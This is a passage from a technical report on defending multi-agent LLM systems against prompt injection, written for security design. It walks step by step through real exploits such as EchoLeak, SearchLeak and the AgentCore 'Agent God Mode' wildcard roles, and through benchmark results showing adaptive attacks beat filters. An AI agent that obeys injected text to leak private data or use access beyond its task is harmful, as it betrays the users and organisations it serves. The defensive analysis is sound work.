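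Saved conversations and stored answers need the same treatment. If the system stores the answer to a finance manager's question and reuses it when a clerk asks something similar, it skips both the search and the filter.

### EchoLeak

Permission filters stop employees from reading documents through an agent that they couldn't open themselves. The filters are much weaker against an outsider whose text reaches an agent working for someone with broad access. EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, is a well-documented example.

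Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files, internal sites and chats. Only employees can use it, and it can read whatever the employee asking the question can read. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails along with the company's own documents.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, used this to extract data:

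1. The researchers sent an e-mail with hidden instructions for Copilot. They wrote it as if it were addressed to the human recipient, and Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts did not flag it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. The search returned part of the e-mail, which entered the same context as internal information.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive data from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed most outside links but missed one way of writing them.
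4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address and the data in it. The browser would contact only approved domains, so the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list.

The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, so they couldn't optimise the e-mail for it. They wrote a long one that covered several common workplace subjects, expecting the system to split it into chunks that would match different questions. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved the e-mail even though it lacked the kind of optimised string that Chang and colleagues used.

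The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Labs disclosed the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published the details on June 11. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to Ravia, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

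Ravia calls the underlying flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is the confused-deputy problem again, with Copilot as the deputy. Checking the employee's permissions doesn't prevent it, because she was allowed to read the data.

The attack is "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the e-mail or follow a link. The leak happens only when she asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the e-mail, so an attacker can't control the timing or which documents will be in the context. Ravia gives no success rate.

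People disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, though the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a comment on Ravia's article of the same name, describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia answers that the earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or tightly limited what data could leave.

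Willison attributes such leaks to combining private data, exposure to malicious text and a way for data to get out. The fixes that Reddy and Gujral describe mostly address the last of these. Microsoft began removing embedded images and the troublesome kind of link from incoming outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's searches in some situations. The second change goes further because it separates untrusted text from private data, but it also prevents Copilot from using outside e-mails that the employee needs.

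### Later cases

GeminiJack, which Noma Security disclosed in December 2025, worked in a similar way on Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could share a document about budgets that contained hidden instructions, and the victim would get no notification. When an employee later searched for the company's budgets, Gemini would retrieve the document and carry out the instructions, SecurityWeek reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise interacts with its retrieval and indexing systems and fully separated it from Vertex AI Search, another Google search product.

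Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another leak from Copilot, through its enterprise search. The instructions came in a link to Microsoft's own website rather than in a stored document, so the victim had to click once. Copilot then searched her mailbox with her full permissions and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's filter made the answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing it, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved domain, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

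Microsoft rated this flaw critical as well and has fixed it. As in EchoLeak, which became public about a year earlier, the attacker used an approved Microsoft service to get data out. Restricting who can write to a store isn't enough to prevent such attacks. In SearchLeak, the attacker added nothing to the mailbox and needed only Copilot's right to search it on the victim's behalf.

The pump company would face the same problem if a customer's ticket contained instructions and a finance manager, who may read every invoice, asked the company's supervisor agent about that customer's complaint. The same request from a clerk would expose far less, provided that the finance agent's searches were limited by the clerk's permissions.

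The closest 2026 parallel to EchoLeak is SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses in Salesforce's Agentforce agents. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that attackers could use prompt injection to extract customer records without the victim clicking anything. The data left through DNS lookups, as in the leaks from AgentCore's and ChatGPT's code interpreters.

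PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a similar leak from Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's products. An indirect injection sent support tickets and internal documents to the attacker's server. The organisation had restricted web search in its settings, but the data left through a route that those settings did not cover.

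## Can filters, guardrails and more robust models stop the injection?

Permissions limit which documents and tools an agent can reach, but an attacker whose text controls the agent can still use the ones it can reach. Developers therefore also try to stop the injection itself by adding rules to the system prompt, screening what the model reads, authenticating messages between agents, and training models to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. These defences stop many attacks, and the best current models resist most attempts. But in the strongest tests, attackers who could keep revising their text eventually got past every model and input classifier they faced.

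### What each defence examines

A system-prompt rule is an added instruction about how the model should treat other text, for example that it should read customers' tickets as information and never as instructions. One version, called spotlighting, marks the untrusted text, for example with special characters, so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model reads the request last. Neither version examines the text, so the model has to apply the rule itself while reading the attack in the same sequence of tokens.

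An input classifier is a separate, usually small model that labels text as safe or suspicious before the agent's model reads it. Bedrock's pre-processing stage and guardrails are controls of this kind. Unit 42 notes that developers can adjust the guardrails for each agent. Pre-processing checks only the clerk's request, which was harmless, so it would not catch an instruction in a ticket that the pump company's support agent retrieves later.

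Checks between agents screen the text that moves within the system. *ChannelGuard* (2026) applies them to tool outputs, memory and messages between agents, and its evaluation records what stopped each attack. That record is useful because the model may have refused the attack without the filter's help. A developer who wrongly credits the filter could lose the protection by switching to a cheaper model.

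A digital signature is a code that the sender computes from a message with a secret key. The receiver can use it to check who sent the message and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not to judge the content.

Developers train the model to resist injections by showing it examples of them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. The protection depends on how well the model generalises to attacks it has not seen.

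### Why stopping a fixed set of attacks says little

Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks stopped every attack that Unit 42 had demonstrated, which is a good reason to turn it on. But Unit 42 had developed those attacks with the guardrail off, and it doesn't report trying to rewrite them to get past it. The result therefore shows only that the guardrail stops a handful of known attacks, and a real attacker can reword a blocked prompt and try again.

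*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to make a model break its own rules). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed several texts, scored how close each came to producing the desired action, and used the best ones to write the next batch.

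Against existing attacks, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had held the success rate to as little as 1%, and a trained model called MetaSecAlign had held it to 2%. The revised attacks did far better:

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of revised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark the untrusted text, or repeat the user's request after it | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
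| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on a benchmark suited to it, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They also gave the attacker advantages, including ample computing power and the classifier's confidence score after every try. A customer filing tickets wouldn't see that score, but most of these classifiers are publicly available, so a capable attacker could practise on a copy first.

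Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 people, who collectively succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated search.

Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary company policy and presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task. A classifier strict enough to flag them would also flag many genuine documents. The pump company would have the same problem, because its tickets and manuals are full of procedures required before a repair or a refund.

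*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a separate study in which adaptive attacks beat each of the eight defences tested against indirect injection more than half the time. The paper recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, so that a text has to evade all of them at once. That should make an attack harder, but Nasr and colleagues got past several guardrails used together.

### What a classifier does not look for

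*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier on attacks that falsify the data an agent relies on without telling it to do anything new. The classifier flagged 326 of 935 instruction injections (34.9%) but none of the 108 data attacks.

The data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 50.0% with the classifier. Instruction injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time even without a defence, which the paper attributes to the model's training. In this test, the classifier targeted attacks that the model already resisted and missed those that worked. However, the instruction attacks came from an existing benchmark, so the 0.2% does not measure how well the model would resist revised ones.

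*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 56 attack scenarios and 19 models, found that classifiers built for chatbots transferred poorly to instructions hidden in an agent's working environment. The most effective single defence was to strengthen the instructions given to the model, though the effect on usefulness varied between models. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that defensive prompts made no measurable difference to which attacks succeeded. The findings seem to conflict, probably because firmer instructions help against attacks written without them in mind, but help much less once the attacker adapts.

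### Four defences in a group of six agents

Paul and Nandy tested defences on a system of six agents that analysed companies' financial filings. One agent supervised the other five, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. Paul and Nandy prepared 50 payloads for each of 14 attack vectors, each a combination of a route and a method. An attempt succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three.

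Poisoned documents worked best, at 48%, followed by instructions in the responses of outside software services, at 44%. The four vectors that used messages between agents averaged 31%, ranging from 26% for diverting the chain of delegation to 36% for instructions in a compromised agent's reply.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences, separately and together:

- Signing gives every message between agents a signature and a provenance record, which lists the agents that contributed to it.
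- Sanitisation checks each message's format and length and runs a classifier that looks for instructions.
- Role-limited tools use access tokens so that an agent cannot call tools outside its role, whatever its model outputs.
- Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with the expected pattern.

| Defence | User's request | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Supervisor's coordination |
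|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

No single defence worked well against every kind of attack, which supports combining defences. Sanitisation mattered most for tool outputs, which is how a customer's ticket would reach an agent. Limiting the agents' tools stopped every attempt in the tests to call a tool outside an agent's role, but the agents still followed many injected instructions within their roles.

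The size of the improvement is much less certain. Paul and Nandy rewrote payloads that failed against the system-prompt rules, but then used the same fixed set against the four defences, so only the undefended system faced attacks adapted to it. They acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. The three models tested also date from 2024.

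Some of the numbers do not fit together. Paul and Nandy report that all four defences reduced overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%, weighted across the vectors. Weighting the combined rates in the table by the number of vectors in each category gives about 3.2%:

(3 × 3.8 + 4 × 4.6 + 4 × 1.2 + 3 × 3.4) / 14 = 3.2

If each vector had 50 attempts, the average over four vectors would be a multiple of 0.5%, but 2.8%, 4.6% and 1.2% are not. The defended tests may have used a different number of attempts, but the paper does not report one. The figures are better evidence of which defences help against which vectors than of how much risk remains.

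The defences added 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds, a delay few users would notice. False alarms are more of a nuisance. The sanitiser's classifier flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and if those errors are independent, a task with 15 messages has about a 29% chance (1 − 0.977¹⁵) of at least one.

### What a signature proves

Signing produced the largest reduction in the table, but the explanation is weak. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but it doesn't prove that the message is free of an attacker's text. If the pump company's support agent repeats a customer's hidden instructions in its reply, it signs that reply with its own key, and the supervisor finds the signature valid.

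Paul and Nandy define response poisoning as a compromised agent putting instructions into its own output. The attacker does not need to forge a signature in that case, so their argument that signing prevents response poisoning because injected instructions cannot forge one does not hold.

They don't claim that signing stops another of the four message attacks, in which an agent's long replies push the receiver's standing instructions out of its context. This attack succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had left that rate unchanged, the average over the four attacks would be at least 7% (28 ÷ 4), but the table gives 2.8%. Something other than the signatures must have helped lower the rate, or the test may have used forged messages that a real attacker would not need.

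The provenance record could help more than the signature. If it named the customer's ticket as a source, the supervisor's software could treat the whole reply as untrusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that other agents' earlier outputs are untrusted, as are web pages and e-mails. Signing is still useful where someone might access the channel between agents and impersonate the supervisor, but the attacks that spread from a ticket or a web page did not require such access.

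### How often current models give way

Models differ so much that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of filter. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a comparison of 27 models on injections that present a dangerous action as necessary for the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. The trials took place in a sandbox, and the figures count attempts rather than successful thefts.

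The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference, and both groups had exceptions with high rates. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The result still matters for a company that wants a cheap model for its busiest agent. At the pump company that would be the support agent, which reads everything customers write.

Wording had a large effect too. In paired tests, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the injection was crude and 45.9% when it appeared to be part of the task. For Gemma 3 12B, the rate rose from zero to 57.1%. A company that tested its agents only with crude injections would badly underestimate the risk. Latam-GPT was an exception, becoming less likely to comply in Spanish. All the paired tests used one author's collection of scenarios.

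The most demanding recent test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 AI agents in eight teams to search for injections. The agents shared notes and a list of the best attempts so far. Each could query the target up to 20 times per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The table shows how often the agents succeeded in 100 scenarios when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker tested.

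| Target model | Success within 150 queries | Success within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so a complete product might do better. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's pulse while booking a tutoring session. The researchers chose these because a model may refuse a harmful action because of the harm, even when it has accepted the injected text as an instruction. The rates therefore measure how often models follow injected instructions, and some of these models might refuse to steal an invoice. That is only limited reassurance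 for the pump company, whose agents routinely look up invoices and send e-mails.

A stronger attacker made a large difference, so a model that passes today's tests may do worse as attackers get access to better models. When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted at least 99% of attacks within 150 queries. Hiding the target's reasoning helped somewhat. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Argon in 8% of scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning, which gives developers a reason not to show an agent's reasoning to users.

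Other figures for current models come from easier or less documented tests. The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks in late 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Argon's 2.3% is compatible with the 34% that Kurakin and colleagues found, because their attackers had over 20 times as many attempts and a different set of tasks.

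Developers' own reports are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it covers, but this ranking doesn't show how much risk remains. In agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so developers can't assume that a model that resists injection better will also be more cautious about the action requested. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. Such percentages mean little without the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

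### Many attempts at a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts for the same chance. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

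*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 prompt-injection attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. At 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 140 independent attempts. The competitors had an advantage over most outside attackers because they could see the whole conversation, but an attack counted only if they hid it from the user.

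Attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same ticket 100 times gains nothing if the model always ignores it, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. If every query to Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a 13% success rate after 150 queries would imply about 26% after 320. The agents reached 34%, though with only 100 scenarios, part of that gap could be chance. Attackers can also reuse successful texts. In the competition, attacks that succeeded against the most robust models worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

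### Filters as one layer

The same arithmetic is also the best argument for filters, because a company can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If a classifier detects 34.9% of injections, as Llama Prompt Guard 2 did, and its detections are independent, the chance that it misses all of an attacker's first ten tickets is 0.651¹⁰, or about 1.4%. If the pump company responds to a detection by suspending the customer's account and inspecting earlier tickets, even a mediocre classifier could end an attack before it succeeds. A company that silently discards flagged tickets loses most of this benefit. Attackers can also reduce it by opening several accounts, or by practising on a copy of the classifier until a text passes.

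Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tested, but they still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks. Kurakin and colleagues likewise conclude that developers should not rely on model training alone.

A filter can be much more reliable when it has something precise to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets in a model's context, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each disclosed all three secrets. The only arrangement that leaked no secrets, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before it reached the user.

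The pump company could use such a filter to stop an agent from printing a password or an access key. Invoice amounts are harder to filter, because an agent can paraphrase them and the same figures belong in some replies but not others. The filter would also have to check every route by which data can leave, including those that bypass the reply to the user, as the DNS leak from ChatGPT's code environment did.

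## Which agents should hold these capabilities, and with what permissions?

Some injections will get past any filter, so a company has to decide in advance how much a manipulated agent could do. The pump company has given each of its four collaborator agents a single capability, but this division offers little protection if one agent's output can determine how another uses its tools.

### Effective authority

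An agent's effective authority is everything that text in its context can cause, including through other agents that act on its output. The support agent can only search tickets and manuals, but if the supervisor relays its replies freely, a customer's ticket can cause another agent to search the invoices or send an e-mail.

Let C(a) be the set of capabilities that agent a holds itself. Its effective authority is

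E(a) = C(a) ∪ C(b₁) ∪ C(b₂) ∪ …

where b₁, b₂ and so on are all the agents that act on a's text, whether they receive it directly or through others.

If the supervisor relays text freely, each of the four agents can influence all four capabilities, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 agent-capability pairs. If the company instead lets the finance agent shape requests to the analysis agent but blocks all other influence between agents, five pairs remain: each agent's own capability, plus the finance agent's influence over the code interpreter.

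The number rises quickly as the company adds links, and two more would double it. If the company also lets the support agent's text reach the finance agent and the analysis agent's text reach the mail agent, the four agents form a chain. The support agent can then influence four capabilities, the finance agent three, the analysis agent two and the mail agent one, for a total of ten. The count helps a developer find paths but doesn't measure risk, because a path from customers' tickets to outgoing mail is far more dangerous than one from invoices to a calculation.

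An ordinary list of access rights can hide these paths. The clerk may message the supervisor, and the supervisor may ask the finance agent for invoices. Each right looks harmless by itself, but Siu and colleagues warn that individually safe actions can combine into a violation. In their permission graph, a connection means that one source may access or influence another.

The software that carries the messages has to enforce the limits on relaying, because the supervisor's model may not follow a rule in its prompt. In the five-pair design, the software shows the support agent's reply to the clerk but keeps that reply out of the context in which the supervisor chooses its other calls. The software can still take the complaint's number from the ticket system's records and pass it to the finance agent. A wrong number could bring up the wrong complaint, but it can't carry an instruction.

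### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison blames leaks like EchoLeak on the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". If an agent lacks any one of the three, this kind of theft fails.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

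- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent should not work unsupervised on a task that requires all three, and a person might have to approve its actions. The last property is broader than Willison's version because it includes changes such as deleting a record.

Most of the pump company's agents pass this test when the company checks them one at a time:

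| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customers' tickets | Personal details in tickets | None |
| Finance agent | Any delivery notes copied onto invoices | Invoices | None |
| Analysis agent | Text in the files it receives | Those same files | None, if its interpreter has no network access or execution role |
| Mail agent | Depends on who influenced the draft | Depends on what the draft contains | E-mail to any address |

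The company can't classify the mail agent without knowing where its drafts come from. If the supervisor relays text freely, a draft can contain an invoice and follow a customer's instructions, so the group has all three properties even though the first three agents pass. The attack in the OMNI-LEAK experiment followed such a path. A company has to apply the rule to every path through the group, from the incoming text to the last tool that acts on it.

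Breaking such a path requires something the attacker's instructions can't pass through, such as a fixed tool that returns only an order number and the amount of a duplicate charge. A new session with an empty context also works, provided nobody copies the old text into it. A summary by another model does not reliably break the path, since the planted instructions in OMNI-LEAK still worked after a paraphrase.

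Neither rule covers every kind of harm. An agent that reads tickets and issues refunds may have no private data, yet a false ticket could still cost the company money. The Rule of Two would allow this agent because it has only two of the properties. A false pressure limit in a manual could also damage a pump without any data leaving the company.

The rules are also harder to apply than they look, because a company has to identify every route by which data can leave. Data has left through domain name lookups, images in answers and approved storage services, all in systems whose designers had tried to restrict outside connections. Memory shared between sessions causes a similar problem, because an instruction that the agent saves in one session can influence it in a later one.

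Many useful jobs also require all three properties. To answer a complaint about a double charge, the system has to read what the customer wrote, look at invoices and send a reply. The company can't remove any of these properties and still do the job, but it can narrow the tools or insert a break.

### Agent God Mode

Cloud permissions can connect two agents that never exchange messages, and a developer who studies only the supervisor's messages would miss this connection.

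Unit 42 found such connections in roles generated by AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore, a command-line program. When a developer deployed an agent, the toolkit could create the agent's runtime, a memory store, a repository for its container image (the packaged copy of its software) and an execution role. The role's permissions used wildcards, so they covered every resource of a given type in the account.

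| Resources the role covered | What an attacker in control of one agent could do |
|---|---|
| Every code interpreter | Run programs with that interpreter's permissions |
| Every agent's memory | Read or alter the memory, given its identifier |
| Every container image | Download other agents' software and the files packaged with it |
| Every agent runtime | Call other agents, including more privileged ones |

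Access to interpreters matters because each custom interpreter can have its own execution role, and a program runs with the interpreter's permissions, not those of the agent that called it. Suppose the pump company had used the toolkit's role for its support agent and had let the analysis agent's interpreter read the invoice store. An attacker who controlled the support agent could have run a program in that interpreter and read the invoices, even though the support agent's own role did not cover them. In an account with 20 agents that each need their own interpreter, the wildcard allows 400 agent-interpreter pairs when only 20 are needed.

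Reading another agent's memory required its identifier, which an attacker would not normally know. Unit 42 found a way to get it:

1. The researchers used one agent's role to obtain a token for the image repositories.
2. They used this token to download the container image of another agent.
3. They found the identifier of that agent's memory in a file inside the image.

With the identifier, an attacker could copy the other agent's conversations or plant false ones. Unit 42 named the combined weakness "Agent God Mode."

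The study assumes that the attacker already controls an agent, so it doesn't measure how often prompt injection would give an attacker that control. Unit 42 demonstrated the image download and the recovery of the identifier, but it inferred the route through other agents' interpreters from the wording of the role. The attacker also needs a way to make these calls, such as running code where the agent's credentials are available. An agent whose only tool searches tickets would have the permissions but no obvious means of using them. That limit is unreliable, because an agent often gains tools after its role is in place.

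Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on November 17, 2025. On January 28, 2026, AWS said that the generated roles did not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system." It also added a warning to its documentation that the roles were meant for development and testing. Customers therefore have to fix the roles themselves, and a prototype that goes into production with its original role keeps its wildcard permissions.

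The current defaults look narrower, although AWS's documents don't settle what every tool generates:

- AWS's *Runtime Permissions* recommends a newer program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. The old toolkit still creates a role if the developer doesn't supply one. The role printed in the guide gives no access to interpreters, memories or other agents, but the guide doesn't state that the toolkit generates exactly this role.
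- AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* prints a similar role for agents that run from container images. Like the toolkit guide's role, it can still download every image in the account's region, which was how Unit 42 obtained the memory identifier.
- AWS's *Security and access controls* covers the ready-made harness. Its sample role can use only AWS's built-in interpreters and the agent's own memory, and developers have to add each custom interpreter by name. If they supply no role, the CLI creates one with permissions for the features they have configured.

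AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* nevertheless advises against using any CLI-generated policy in production, because these policies grant broad access. The harness also runs on the public network by default, so developers have to change that setting to restrict outgoing connections.

### A scoped version of the pump company

In its security advice on agents, AWS recommends asking how much damage an agent could do outside its intended use, as well as what it needs for its job. The agent might cause that damage because of an injection, a misunderstood request or a compromised tool. For the pump company, this leads to the following limits.

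| Limit | In the pump company | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A separate execution role for each interpreter, or none | The interpreter for complaints has no role, and the one for monthly sales reports can read one folder | Misuse the files supplied for a complaint, or read the sales folder |
| Only the task's files | The finance agent supplies one customer's invoice lines, and the interpreter's session ends when the task does | Falsify the result for that customer |
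| No egress by default | Programs can't use the internet, look up outside names or reach storage the company hasn't approved | Put data in the program's output, which returns to the agent |
| Stores divided by audience and by who can write | Manuals, tickets, contracts and invoices are in separate stores | Plant text in a store that accepts outsiders' text |
| The user's identity carried to retrieval | Each search applies the permissions of the employee who logged in | Retrieve anything that employee may read |
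| Short-lived permissions that can only shrink | Each request creates a permission for one complaint, which expires after ten minutes | Misuse that permission until it expires |

The stores need to be divided both by who can read them and by who can add text to them, because these are often different people. If only finance staff may open contracts and invoices, a company that divided its stores by reader alone would put both in the same store. But if customers' delivery notes appear on invoices, outsiders can add text to that store, and a planted note could turn up in a search about contract prices. Separate stores let the company keep outsiders' text out of contract searches.

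Roles can combine permissions in a similar way. If the two interpreters shared a role, a malicious attachment to a complaint could reach the sales folder. According to AWS, each AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools, works under a single execution role. A company that put all its tools behind one gateway would have to give that role the AWS permissions they all need.

#### Narrowing a role for one task

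A developer can't narrow an execution role for individual requests in AgentCore's runtime settings. AWS suggests that the agent's code request temporary credentials with a session policy, a further restriction that applies only to those credentials. The result is

effective permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

so a session policy can take permissions away but never add any. If a role can read invoices from all 12 months and the session policy allows only March, the credentials work only for March. A developer can use separate credentials for each tool in this way, even when one agent holds several tools.

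The restriction fails if a manipulated program runs in the same virtual machine, where it can read the execution role's original credentials. If that role is allowed to request the temporary credentials, the program could request them again without the session policy. Software outside that virtual machine should therefore issue the narrow credentials, so that the program never has access to broader ones.

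The permission to switch roles is also risky. In the harness, some model settings let a caller attempt to switch to another role, and AWS suggests denying that permission wherever the agent doesn't need it. A company can also attach a permission boundary to a role, which limits what the role can do even if someone later adds a broad permission by mistake.

#### Carrying the user's identity

Permission filters at retrieval are useful only if the store can identify the user. The AgentCore harness can pass an employee's identity to the tools only when the employee's request arrives with a signed login token from an identity provider. If the pump company's application calls the harness with its own AWS credentials, the tools can't apply permissions for individual users.

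AgentCore can also accept a user's name as plain text without verifying it. AWS advises against this in production unless another system has already established who the user is. An application that copied the name from a request could let one employee impersonate another.

The company also has to track which user each session belongs to, because AgentCore doesn't enforce this. Otherwise, a programming error could place a warehouse worker in a session that still contains files from a finance manager's request.

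Callers may also be able to change the agent's instructions. The harness can load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, and it treats their contents as trusted. A caller can set a field in each request to load skills from a different source. The pump company's application should remove this field from employees' requests, because anyone who can set it can supply their own instructions and scripts.

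### Permissions that shrink at each handover

The clerk's request passes through the supervisor to the finance agent and then to the analysis agent. In many systems, the first agent receives a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, and passes it unchanged to the others. Every agent then has all the permissions that any of them needs, and an attacker who steals the token can use it elsewhere.

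Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, ask what would limit an attacker who fully controlled a model's output. They derive eight requirements and compare them with nine existing standards and technologies:

- OpenID Connect, for logging users in
- OAuth 2.1, for giving software access on a user's behalf
- OAuth Token Exchange, for swapping one token for another and recording the handover
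- SPIFFE, for giving each running program a cryptographic identity
- Mutual TLS and DPoP, two ways of tying a token to its holder
- Macaroons and Biscuit, tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them
- The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP)

| Requirement | Which standards can provide it directly |
|---|---|
| A record traces each permission back to a person | OAuth Token Exchange, Macaroons, Biscuit |
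| Each handover can only narrow permissions | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| A stolen token doesn't work for another program | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
| Tokens expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, OAuth Token Exchange, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE |
| A withdrawn permission stops working promptly everywhere | None, though five do so partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | None, though five do so partly |
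| Software outside the model makes the decision | OAuth 2.1, Macaroons, Biscuit |

No standard meets all eight requirements, and none fully covers withdrawal or logging. Several could be combined to cover most of the rest, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard way to combine them when one agent delegates to another. Some standards let developers put the decision outside the model, but none requires them to.

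The researchers based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and they invite readers to check the ratings. In one comparison, MCP is rated as having partial support for changing keys and withdrawing permissions but none for logging. In another, it is rated as having partial support for logging but none for the other two. These differences don't affect the main finding that no single standard is sufficient.

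Dantuluri and Sundi also found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight requirements by default. They ran an attack scenario in LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add one. MCP partly met some of the requirements, but it does not narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another.

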